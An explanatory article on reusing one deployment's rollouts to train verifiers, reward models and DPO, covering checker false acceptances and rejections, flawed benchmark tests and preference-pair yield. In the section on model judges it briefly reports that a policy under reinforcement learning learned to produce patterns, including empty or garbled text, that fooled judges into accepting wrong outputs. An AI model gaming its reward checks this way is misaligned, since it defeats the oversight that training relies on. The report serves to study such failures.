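# Reusing one deployment's rollouts to train verifiers, reward models and preference learning

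## What are rollouts, and why use one batch of them more than once?

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Eight attempts at the same question, called rollouts, can therefore give eight different answers, often some right and some wrong. To train a model, developers collect many answers to each question, mark them as good or bad, and adjust the model to produce more of the good kind. Generating the answers takes a lot of computing time, yet common training methods use each answer for a single update, or keep the good answers and delete the others. The same marked answers can also train models that recognise a correct answer or rank answers by quality, and they can teach the original model what to avoid.

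### A batch of 10,000 prompts, eight times each

Suppose a model answers 10,000 mathematics problems eight times each, and a program checks every final answer against an answer key. This produces 80,000 outputs, each marked correct or incorrect.

Each output is a *rollout*, meaning everything the model produced in one attempt at one prompt, including any written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The model that produces rollouts is the *policy*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible outputs, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the model's parameters. A *deployment* is one version of a policy, run with fixed settings and tools over a set of prompts. It can be a run that only collects data or a product with paying users.

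Lambert arranges such a batch as a matrix with one row per prompt and one column per attempt, so the example has 10,000 rows and eight columns. Each row is a *group*, meaning all the rollouts that one policy produced for the same prompt. The program with the answer key is a *checker*, which accepts or rejects each output. A prompt's *pass rate* is the probability that a new rollout for it is accepted. A *mixed group* has at least one accepted and one rejected output.

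The batch can train two further kinds of model. A *verifier* estimates whether an output is correct. Unlike the checker above, which needs an answer key or a set of tests, a trained verifier can judge outputs to prompts that have neither. A *reward model* scores an output, and developers usually train it on *preference pairs*, each consisting of two outputs to the same prompt with one marked as better. The literature uses these terms more loosely. In *From Rollouts to Recipes* (2026), for instance, a policy generates $G$ responses per prompt and an "outcome-level verifier" marks each one 0 or 1, which is the checker's job.

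### Where groups come from

In a dedicated sampling run, a developer uses the policy only to collect data, and can freely choose how many rollouts to draw per prompt. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) drew 100 solutions per problem to train a verifier. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, drew only four per query. Lambert says successful uses of rejection sampling, a method explained below, have drawn 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

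Best-of-N serving also produces a group of outputs for every request. The system generates N outputs, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, which leaves the operator with N − 1 other scored outputs. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. According to the forum notice *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can return several responses to one task and let the user pick an approach. In both cases, the outputs that were not chosen may still be correct.

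Reinforcement learning runs are probably the richest source of rollouts. The policy generates outputs, receives a reward for each and shifts towards the outputs with higher rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, requires a group of $G$ sampled responses for each prompt, as *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) explains. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the response's weight. A correct answer therefore gets a large positive weight if the policy usually fails the problem and a small one if the problem is easy. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

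Such runs are close in scale to the example. In the larger of two settings in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, each training step uses 384 problems with eight responses each, or up to 3,072 rollouts. About 26 steps would match the example's 80,000 rollouts. Each response can be up to 65,536 tokens long, so a step would generate about 200 million tokens if every response reached the limit. However, the run is not strictly one source, because the policy changes with every update. The 26 steps are 26 deployments of slightly different policies, and a prompt's pass rate drifts from one to the next.

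*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor serves versions of its Composer model to users, observes how they respond and aggregates those responses into rewards. Such traffic is enormous in volume and reflects real work. But a live product normally gives one output per prompt, so there is no second rollout to compare with the first unless the product offers several at once, as Codex does.

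### What rejection-sampling fine-tuning leaves unused

The simplest way to learn from a marked batch is to imitate the accepted outputs. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, named the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It has three steps: sample several outputs per prompt, delete those that the checker rejects, and train on the rest exactly as one would train on human-written answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) puts it in a form equivalent to

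$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim S'}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad S' = \{\, y \in S : \text{the checker accepts } y \,\}$$

where $S$ is the set of sampled outputs, $S'$ the accepted subset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the accepted outputs. Rejected outputs do not appear in it at all.

Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of a set of grade-school word problems from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. On average, 53.3 of the 100 were correct. They then kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations, which left an average of 5.25 of the 100. Training on these together with the original data raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. With a 33-billion-parameter model, 88.7 of the 100 solutions were correct but only 2.78 were distinct, and accuracy did not improve.

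When a reward model selects outputs, the selection rule determines which ones go unused. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four outputs each. Taking the best output for every prompt keeps five of the twenty. Taking the five highest-scoring outputs overall also keeps five, but two of them belong to the same prompt, and another prompt has none.

Current agent training also discards many rollouts. For *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a weather-reporting agent, a rollout had to earn full credit and call the required tool, among other conditions, to be kept. The 4-billion-parameter model met those two requirements in 31.7% of its rollouts and the 27-billion-parameter model in 55.0%. The developers then kept at most two eligible rollouts per question, so they discarded some successful ones too. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-smith, a collection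 of about 25,000 agent runs on programming tasks, whose creators discarded around 61% of the runs because the final patch failed the tests.

Deleting failed runs makes sense because imitation raises the probability of whatever the text contains, including mistakes. Slinko and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 successful SWE-smith runs, and it solved 30.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. When they added 5,000 failed runs and trained on every step, the figure fell to 28.5%. But when they used another model to flag the harmful steps in the failed runs and did not train on those steps, the figure rose to 32.2%.

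In the same experiments, training on 5,000 failed runs alone, with no filtering, also gave 28.5%, against 7.0% for the model before training. So training on failed runs gave most of the benefit of training on successful ones, at least here. But a stronger model had produced the runs, and a weak model can learn a lot about using tools and navigating code from a stronger model's runs, even when they miss the final fix. A policy would presumably gain much less from imitating its own failures, because they show behavior it already has.

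The model's failed solutions can also serve as examples of wrong answers. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained the policy on correct solutions only, as is usual, and trained a verifier on both correct and incorrect ones. At test time the policy wrote many candidate solutions and the verifier picked one. The paper reports accuracy 4 to 17 percentage points higher than earlier self-improvement and verification methods on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Part of the advantage over plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning comes from extra computation, since the verifier chose among 64 candidates while the plain method had one try. But the extra candidates are useful because the verifier can choose among them, and training it took no rollouts beyond those already needed to train the policy.

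Reinforcement learning uses rejected outputs, since a below-average reward pushes the policy away from them, but it generally uses them only once. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Reusing*, write that generating rollouts often takes over 80% of the computing hours in this stage of training, yet production systems discard each rollout after one update. Using the same batch for several updates would save computation, but it tends to badly damage the policy. The update multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. If a token was very unlikely when it was generated, the denominator is tiny, so a modest change in the policy can increase the ratio by orders of magnitude, and a few rare tokens then dominate the update. Clipping, the standard safeguard, does not prevent this when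 the token belongs to a below-average output.

This problem comes from updating the policy, not from the rollouts. The loss for a separate verifier or reward model has no such ratio, so the same batch can train one without causing this kind of collapse. The verifier or reward model can still overfit, as with any finite dataset.

### Three training objectives

A verifier learns by binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

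$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,z)}\big[\, z \log v_\phi(x,y) + (1-z)\log\big(1 - v_\phi(x,y)\big) \big]$$

Here $z$ is the mark, 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, and $v_\phi(x,y)$ is the probability of correctness that a verifier with parameters $\phi$ assigns to output $y$ for prompt $x$. The average is over all marked outputs. When the verifier assigns a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 if the output was accepted and about 2.3 if it was rejected, so confident errors add the most to the loss. In a common variant, which Lambert also describes, the verifier makes a prediction at every token, and the final mark is the target for every prediction.

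This loss trains on single labelled outputs. Lambert stresses that an output doesn't need to be paired with a second one to the same prompt. In the example, all 80,000 rollouts can be used, including those from groups where every attempt failed.

A reward model usually learns from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which the chance that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

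$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y^+) - r_\psi(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

In this formula, $y^+$ is the better output of a preference pair and $y^-$ the worse one, $r_\psi$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\psi$, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*. A margin of 2 means that the model gives the better output an 88% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13. If the margin is −2, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not fix an absolute scale. An answer that scores 3 on one problem is therefore not necessarily more likely to be right than an answer that scores 1 on another.

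Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same comparison to the policy itself and dispenses with a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard aim of preference training, which is to earn a high reward without straying far from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi^*$ that best meets this aim has a known form, and solving that form for the reward expresses it through probabilities. The reward of an output equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, its probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a correction of $\beta \log Z(x)$. Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the aim penalises distance from the reference, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output to the prompt. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. But it depends only on the prompt,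 so when both outputs of a pair answer the same prompt it cancels out of the margin. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ then gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

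Training normally starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of $y^+$ relative to $y^-$, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the pairs as the reference whenever it is available, which it usually is when the rollouts come from a single deployment. Such rollouts also start out *on-policy*, meaning that they come from the model being trained. Outputs from another model or an earlier version are called *off-policy*. Lambert notes that writers on preference training use "on-policy" more loosely, for any output from the same edition of the model before preference training began. In the strict sense, a stored batch stops being on-policy after the first update.

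The Bradley-Terry and DPO losses both need preference pairs, and the same pairs can serve for both. A checker that only marks outputs right or wrong can't rank two correct answers, so it can supply pairs only from groups that contain both right and wrong outputs. A group with three accepted and five rejected outputs provides three examples for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, eight for a verifier, and up to fifteen pairs for the pairwise losses. A single marked output from a live product can go into a verifier's training set, but neither pairwise loss can use it until someone generates a second output for the same prompt and compares the two.

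## How is an output marked as accepted or rejected?

The training objectives above treat every mark as true, but a mark reflects only what a checking procedure can detect. The procedure may be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs tests on code, a person who ranks two outputs, or another model that gives a score. In a live product, users' actions can also serve as marks. All of these procedures accept some wrong outputs (*false acceptances*) and reject some correct ones (*false rejections*).

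### Matching a final answer

In mathematics, the checker usually takes the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box at the end of the solution, and compares it with the answer key using hand-written rules. This takes little compute and rarely accepts a wrong answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers of this kind on solutions from an open reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted matched the key, but the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder problem sets. They miss correct answers for mundane reasons, such as a rule that doesn't equate "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

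The problem gets worse as models improve, because stronger models solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to compare. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that another common checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. That is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't comparable with the 14% that Huang and colleagues' checkers missed, which is a share of correct answers. The 38.5% is more worrying for a developer who wants to use rejected outputs as examples of wrong answers. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer or the key, formatting, and notation, such as an interval where the key has an inequality. Early in a reinforcement learning run, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the prompts, while two language models judging the same rollouts found none for 35%.

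### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A matching answer doesn't show that the steps leading to it were sound. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that some of the solutions they labelled correct reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model into six types. One is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another is the "miracle step", where a derivation makes no progress and then suddenly states the correct result.

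Memorisation probably explains many miracle steps. The researchers made the model answer without reasoning and collected its top 64 candidate answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. Larger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. On a set of 32 questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 did so. But the researchers chose those questions because the small model's reasoning had been unsound every time it answered them correctly, so the rates are weak evidence about an ordinary batch.

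*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct answer depends on luck. The researchers collected rollouts from two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models on mathematics problems, kept the first 90% of each rollout's reasoning, and generated new continuations from that point. If the reasoning has settled the answer by then, nearly all the continuations should reach it. For short, correct rollouts on hard problems, only 74% did. Many continuations of incorrect rollouts were correct, so a rejected output can consist mostly of good reasoning. For both correct and incorrect rollouts, the continuations disagreed with the original result more often when the rollout was shorter.

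The experiment measures how firmly the first 90% of the reasoning leads to an answer, not whether the argument is valid. The 74% doesn't mean that a quarter of those answers were guesses, because the last tenth of the reasoning may contain the decisive step, and a second attempt at finishing a sound argument can still go wrong. The method also can't detect memorised answers, because a model that has memorised an answer can produce it in every continuation, however poor the reasoning.

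Qian and colleagues then replaced the original mark with the average over eight continuations as the reward, which roughly doubled the computation spent on rollouts. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, one model's score rose from 91.5% with ordinary rewards to 95.4%, and the other's rose from 89.0% to 90.0%. The team chose each run's best checkpoint using the same competition problems on which it reported results, so the true benefit is hard to determine.

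### Running tests

Tests observe what a program does on the inputs they contain, and nothing else. In benchmarks built from GitHub, they usually come from the change that originally fixed the issue, and the model doesn't see them. Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong have risen as researchers have looked harder:

- Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took patches by three coding tools that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified and ran each project's full test suite on them. On average, 7.8% failed. After inspecting a sample of the remaining suspicious patches by hand, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong.
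- Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, generated stronger tests for the same benchmark, and these rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. In one task, 25 wrong patches had passed because the original test tried only text passwords, never numbers.
- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. They showed that 26% of the distinct passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model were wrong, and could not settle another 37%.

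The patches came from different systems, so better detection can't explain the whole rise.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for over-specific tests and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro trials it audited,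 though it was promoting a rival benchmark.

False rejections are more common on tasks that a model never solves. Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine each requirement in the tests, and counted an error only when the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the task description. In their sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that the model never solved in eight attempts had such a flaw, against 20% of those it sometimes solved. When they added the missing requirement to a flawed task's description, the model solved the task about two more times out of eight on average. When all eight patches for a task are rejected, the cause may therefore be a bad test rather than a hard task.

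### Human rankings and model judges

People can rank outputs that have no answer key or tests, such as essays or explanations. A ranking records the reader's preference, so it misses any error the reader didn't notice, and a clearly written wrong argument may well beat a clumsy correct one. Even experts can't judge every problem. Mang and colleagues dropped four problems from their human review because the annotators couldn't solve them or were unsure about the solution. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, experienced engineers judged 34.1% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks to be broken, while an automated pipeline flagged 27.4%, and the two agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. Each task had five reviewers and a reference solution, so one annotator comparing two long outputs would presumably be less reliable.

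A model judge reads an output, sometimes alongside a reference answer, and returns a verdict or score. It can recognise correct answers in unexpected forms and rank two outputs that both pass the tests. Huang and colleagues used a small model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected, and training with this combined checker raised the policy's average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. But some judges with additional training in verification were easier to exploit during reinforcement learning, even though they were more accurate on a fixed test set. The policy learned to produce patterns that these judges wrongly accepted. Even empty characters or garbled text could fool judges that write out their reasoning, while judges that return only a verdict were much more robust.

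This is less of a danger when the judge is first used after the rollouts are written, because the policy had no chance to adapt to it. It applies in full to rollouts from a reinforcement learning run that used the same judge for its rewards. Judges are also poor at finding flawed reasoning behind a right answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and two large open models with human reviewers on this task, and all three models did badly.

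### How small error rates affect a batch

Let $s$ be the true success rate, meaning the share of a prompt's rollouts that are really correct. Let $a$ be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong output and $b$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. The pass rate is then $p = s(1-b) + (1-s)a$, and the share of accepted outputs that are truly correct is

$$\frac{s(1-b)}{s(1-b) + (1-s)a}$$

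Suppose $a$ is 5% and $b$ is 2%, and take 1,000 rollouts. If half are correct, the checker accepts 490 of the 500 correct ones and 25 of the 500 wrong ones, so 95% of the 515 accepted outputs are correct. If only 100 are correct, it accepts 98 of those and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 69% of the 143 accepted outputs are correct, even though the checker's error rates haven't changed. On easy prompts, the reject labels are the unreliable ones. At a success rate of 90%, the checker rejects 95 wrong outputs and 18 correct ones, so 16% of the rejected outputs are correct.

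At a success rate of 10%, there are 143 accepted and 857 rejected outputs, so pairing every accepted output with every rejected one gives 122,551 preference pairs. The order is right in 83,790 of them (98 × 855), where a correct accepted output is paired with a wrong rejected one. It is reversed in only 90 (45 × 2), where a wrong accepted output is paired with a correct rejected one. In the other 38,671, both outputs are wrong or both are correct, so there is no true order to learn.

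| Type of pair | 50% success rate | 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right order | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| Reversed order | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Both wrong | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| Both correct | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The ratio of reversed to correctly ordered pairs is $ab/\big((1-a)(1-b)\big)$, or about 1 to 930 here. The success rate cancels out, so the ratio is no higher for hard prompts. But hard prompts do produce many more pairs in which both outputs are wrong, and those pairs train a reward model to prefer the kinds of wrong answers that the checker accepts.

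The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same error rates, but evidence from coding tasks contradicts this. If a strict test rejects 90% of correct patches and the other numbers stay the same, only 34% of pairs are in the right order at a success rate of 50%, and 16% are reversed. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a more extreme case, a task whose tests still require the result of an old bug that made an "is not one of" check behave like "is one of". A correct patch fails these tests and a patch that keeps the bug can pass, so most pairs from this task could be reversed.

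### Why selecting the best output also selects errors

A high score can mean that an output is good or that the scorer has overrated it. The more outputs there are to choose from, the more likely it is that at least one is greatly overrated. Suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to one wrong output in a thousand. The chance of at least one such score is 1% among 10 wrong outputs and 63% among 1,000. If there is one, best-of-N will pick it. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their verifier rose as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in coding with some reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples.

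A checker that only accepts or rejects has a related problem when correct outputs are rare. With the error rates above and a true success rate of 1%, only about one in six accepted outputs is correct. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is accepted, but each accepted output is no more likely to be correct. A developer who keeps sampling until every prompt has an accepted output will therefore collect many false acceptances on the hardest prompts.

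The judge's errors matter even with only three candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a model judge to choose among three patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. The patches passed 76.1% of the time on average, and a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. The actual judge reached 78.2%, so it achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

### Reducing the errors

The simplest remedy is to ask the same judge several times and combine the verdicts. This removes random variation but not the mistakes the judge makes every time, which may be the larger part of the error. When Aggarwal and Hu repeated their whole procedure, the result changed for only 6 of 138 tasks.

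Requiring two judges to agree could work far better. If two checkers with the error rates above made independent mistakes, both would accept a wrong output only 0.25% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, the share of accepted outputs that are correct would rise from 69% to 98%, while false rejections would roughly double to 4%. But real judges' mistakes are not independent. In Aggarwal and Hu's validation, GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of sound tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 alone flagged 4%. Requiring both to agree also gave 4%, which was better than using Sol alone but no better than using Opus alone. Agreement worked better for Xu and colleagues, who used it to find correct answers among the rejected ones. They manually checked 200 answers that two models had both called correct and found one error.

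Agreement among outputs can expose a faulty checker. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) recommends inspecting the benchmark when several separately generated programs give the same result and it differs from the expected one. The project found 28 checker defects, 24 of them false rejections, and in all but one case the developers had first blamed the model. Programs that all come from one policy may agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement justifies inspecting the checker but not automatically reversing the mark.

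Tests changed to reject more wrong patches can also reject correct ones, and loosening tests to accept more correct patches can let wrong ones through. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests were over-specific for 53 of 500 tasks until the researchers corrected them by hand. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests of flagged tasks, and 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches then passed. But when they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failing patches also passed, so some of the 61% were probably wrong.

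Zhang and colleagues tested whether more accurate marks produce a better policy. They trained the same model separately on 512 audited tasks and 512 original tasks of similar difficulty, and the audited set gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the false acceptances made no detectable difference. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved didn't help either, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every output is rejected. A verifier does learn from those outputs, so a task whose faulty test rejects all of them can be harmless in reinforcement learning but fill the verifier's training set with correct patches marked as wrong.

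## How much training data does one batch of rollouts yield?

A verifier can train on every marked output, so a batch of 80,000 rollouts provides 80,000 examples. Reward models and DPO need preference pairs, and the number of pairs depends on how the accepted and rejected outputs are distributed across the prompts.

### Counting mixed groups and pairs

Suppose a policy answers a prompt $k$ times, and each output passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ outputs pass with probability $p^k$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. In every other case the group is mixed, so

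$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

To count pairs, take any two outputs in the group. The chance that one passes and the other fails is $2p(1-p)$, because either of them can be the one that passes. There are $k(k-1)/2$ ways to choose two outputs, so the expected number of accepted-rejected pairs is

$$E[\text{pairs}] = k(k-1)\,p(1-p)$$

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives both formulas and shows that they peak at a pass rate of 50%. With eight outputs, a prompt at $p = 0.5$ gives a mixed group 99.2% of the time and 14 pairs on average. At $p = 0.05$, this drops to 33.7% and 2.66 pairs. The figures are the same at $p = 0.95$ because the formulas treat passes and failures alike.

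After sampling, the number of preference pairs in a group is the number of accepted outputs times the number of rejected ones. A group of eight outputs yields 16 pairs if four are accepted and seven if only one is.

### Why the average pass rate misleads

In the example of 10,000 prompts with eight outputs each, suppose that 3,000 prompts are hard, 4,000 are of medium difficulty and 3,000 are easy:

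| Pass rate | Prompts | Mixed groups | Expected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 1,010 | 7,980 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 3,969 | 56,000 |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 1,010 | 7,980 |
| All | 10,000 | about 5,990 | about 72,000 |

If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.5, the same number of rollouts would give about 9,920 mixed groups and 140,000 pairs. Both this batch and the first have an average pass rate of 50%, with about 40,000 accepted and 40,000 rejected outputs. A developer who knew only the average would expect almost twice as many pairs as the first batch contains.

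The difference comes from the spread of the pass rates. If $\bar p$ is the average pass rate over the prompts, the average of $p(1-p)$ equals $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ minus the variance of $p$. Here the average is 0.25 minus 0.1215, so the spread removes nearly half of the pairs. If the policy always solved half of the prompts and never solved the rest, the average pass rate would still be 50%, but there would be no pairs.

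Real problem sets are about as uneven as the example. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used records of Llama-3.1-8B attempting 215,608 mathematics problems 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would have no contrast, meaning that every output has the same mark. Drawing groups from the actual attempts gave 43%. In Zhu and colleagues' four baseline training runs, two on coding and two on mathematics, between 40% and 52% of groups of eight had mixed marks.

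Increasing the group size reduces the share of groups without contrast, but slowly. In Bay and Yearick's data, the share falls to 32% with 16 outputs per prompt and 17% with 64. They also claim, too strongly, that 11.2% of the problems, those the model always or never solved, would lack contrast at any group size. A problem with a pass rate of 1% fails all 64 attempts about half the time, but more attempts would eventually produce a success. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger groups on a small mathematics model partway through reinforcement learning. The share of groups with only correct outputs fell from 35.3% with four outputs per prompt to 10.2% with 256.

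### Why pairs overcount the information

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on margins, and the margins within a group are not independent. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the scores of two accepted outputs, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the scores of two rejected ones. Three of the four margins determine the fourth:

$$r_2 - s_2 = (r_2 - s_1) + (r_1 - s_2) - (r_1 - s_1)$$

Four accepted and four rejected outputs form 16 pairs, each with a score margin, but these margins come from only eight scores. Adding a constant to all eight scores changes no margin, so there are only seven independent differences. A group with one accepted and seven rejected outputs has seven pairs and also seven independent differences, as does every other mixed group of eight. The uneven batch has about 41,900 independent differences, which is 60% of the uniform batch's 69,500, compared with 51% when counting pairs.

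The other pairs still add terms to the loss, but they reuse the same eight marks, including any wrong ones. If the checker wrongly accepted one output in an evenly split group, four of the 16 pairs compare two wrong answers. In a group with only one accepted output, the same error affects all seven pairs. Weighting every pair equally also gives the evenly split group more than twice the influence of the group with one accepted output. Averaging the loss over each group's pairs removes this imbalance.

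The outputs also repeat each other's text. Huang and Wan (2026) found in *PROS* that independent rollouts for the same prompt often share similar early steps. In the LLaMA experiment described earlier, 53 correct solutions per problem contained about five distinct lists of equations. A verifier presumably learns little from the fourth copy of a derivation, so eight outputs can be worth considerably less than eight distinct examples, though nobody seems to have measured how much less.

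This similarity doesn't affect the yield formulas as long as the policy generated each output separately from the start, but the formulas fail when several continuations branch from one opening. Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 50% because half of the possible openings always lead to a correct answer and the other half never do. Eight separate rollouts will almost certainly include both correct and incorrect answers, while eight continuations of one opening will be either all correct or all incorrect. Real openings affect the outcome too, though less strongly. *TRACE* (2026), which samples branching rollouts from an 8-billion-parameter model on questions that require several facts, reports that the steps already taken help to predict whether the continuations succeed, and that predictions improve further into the rollout.

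Zhu and colleagues use this effect to balance successes and failures within a group. When only one or two of eight rollouts succeed, their system replays the beginning of a successful one and has the policy continue from there. When six or seven succeed, it replays the beginning of a failure. In one mathematics run, prompts that had produced one success in eight rollouts averaged 3.87 successes after the replay. With a 14-billion-parameter coding model, the number of mixed groups per step rose from 25.9 to 36.7. But the new outputs share an opening, so they contain less new text than the same number of full rollouts.

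### More prompts or more outputs per prompt?

With a fixed budget of 80,000 rollouts, a developer can cover many prompts thinly or fewer prompts thoroughly. If the mix of difficulties stays as in the example, the choices compare as follows:

| Prompts × outputs | Mixed groups | Expected pairs | Independent differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 × 2 | 10,280 | 10,280 | 10,280 |
| 20,000 × 4 | 9,230 | 30,800 | 27,700 |
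| 10,000 × 8 | 5,990 | 72,000 | 41,900 |
| 5,000 × 16 | 3,680 | 154,200 | 55,200 |

As group size increases down the table, the number of pairs rises fifteenfold, while the number of prompts with any contrast falls by almost two thirds. Choosing a group size by raw pair count would therefore always favour larger groups, even when the additional pairs mostly compare near-copies of the same few answers. Groups of two cover the most prompts, but 74% of those groups contain no pair.

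Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared adding questions with adding solutions per question, using a set of 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series of datasets, they used all the questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. The smallest dataset in each series has about 55,000 solutions, covering 11,000 questions in the first series and 1,375 in the second. At equal size, the data with more questions consistently produced a better model for choosing among candidate answers, and the advantage was larger with 64 candidates than with four.

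Hou and colleagues call their model a reward model, but on mathematics they trained it on single outputs marked right or wrong, so it is a verifier in the sense used here. Their finding may not apply to pairwise training, where a prompt with too few outputs may yield no training data. The number of outputs per prompt can also change which reward model training produces, even if the amount of data stays the same.

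For reinforcement learning of the policy itself, more rollouts per problem can be better than more problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of allocating compute. With a fixed number of rollouts per update, more problems worked best when the total budget was small, and more rollouts per problem worked best when it was large. The benefit of adding rollouts per problem eventually levelled off. In one setting, up to 2,048 per problem did no better than 512.

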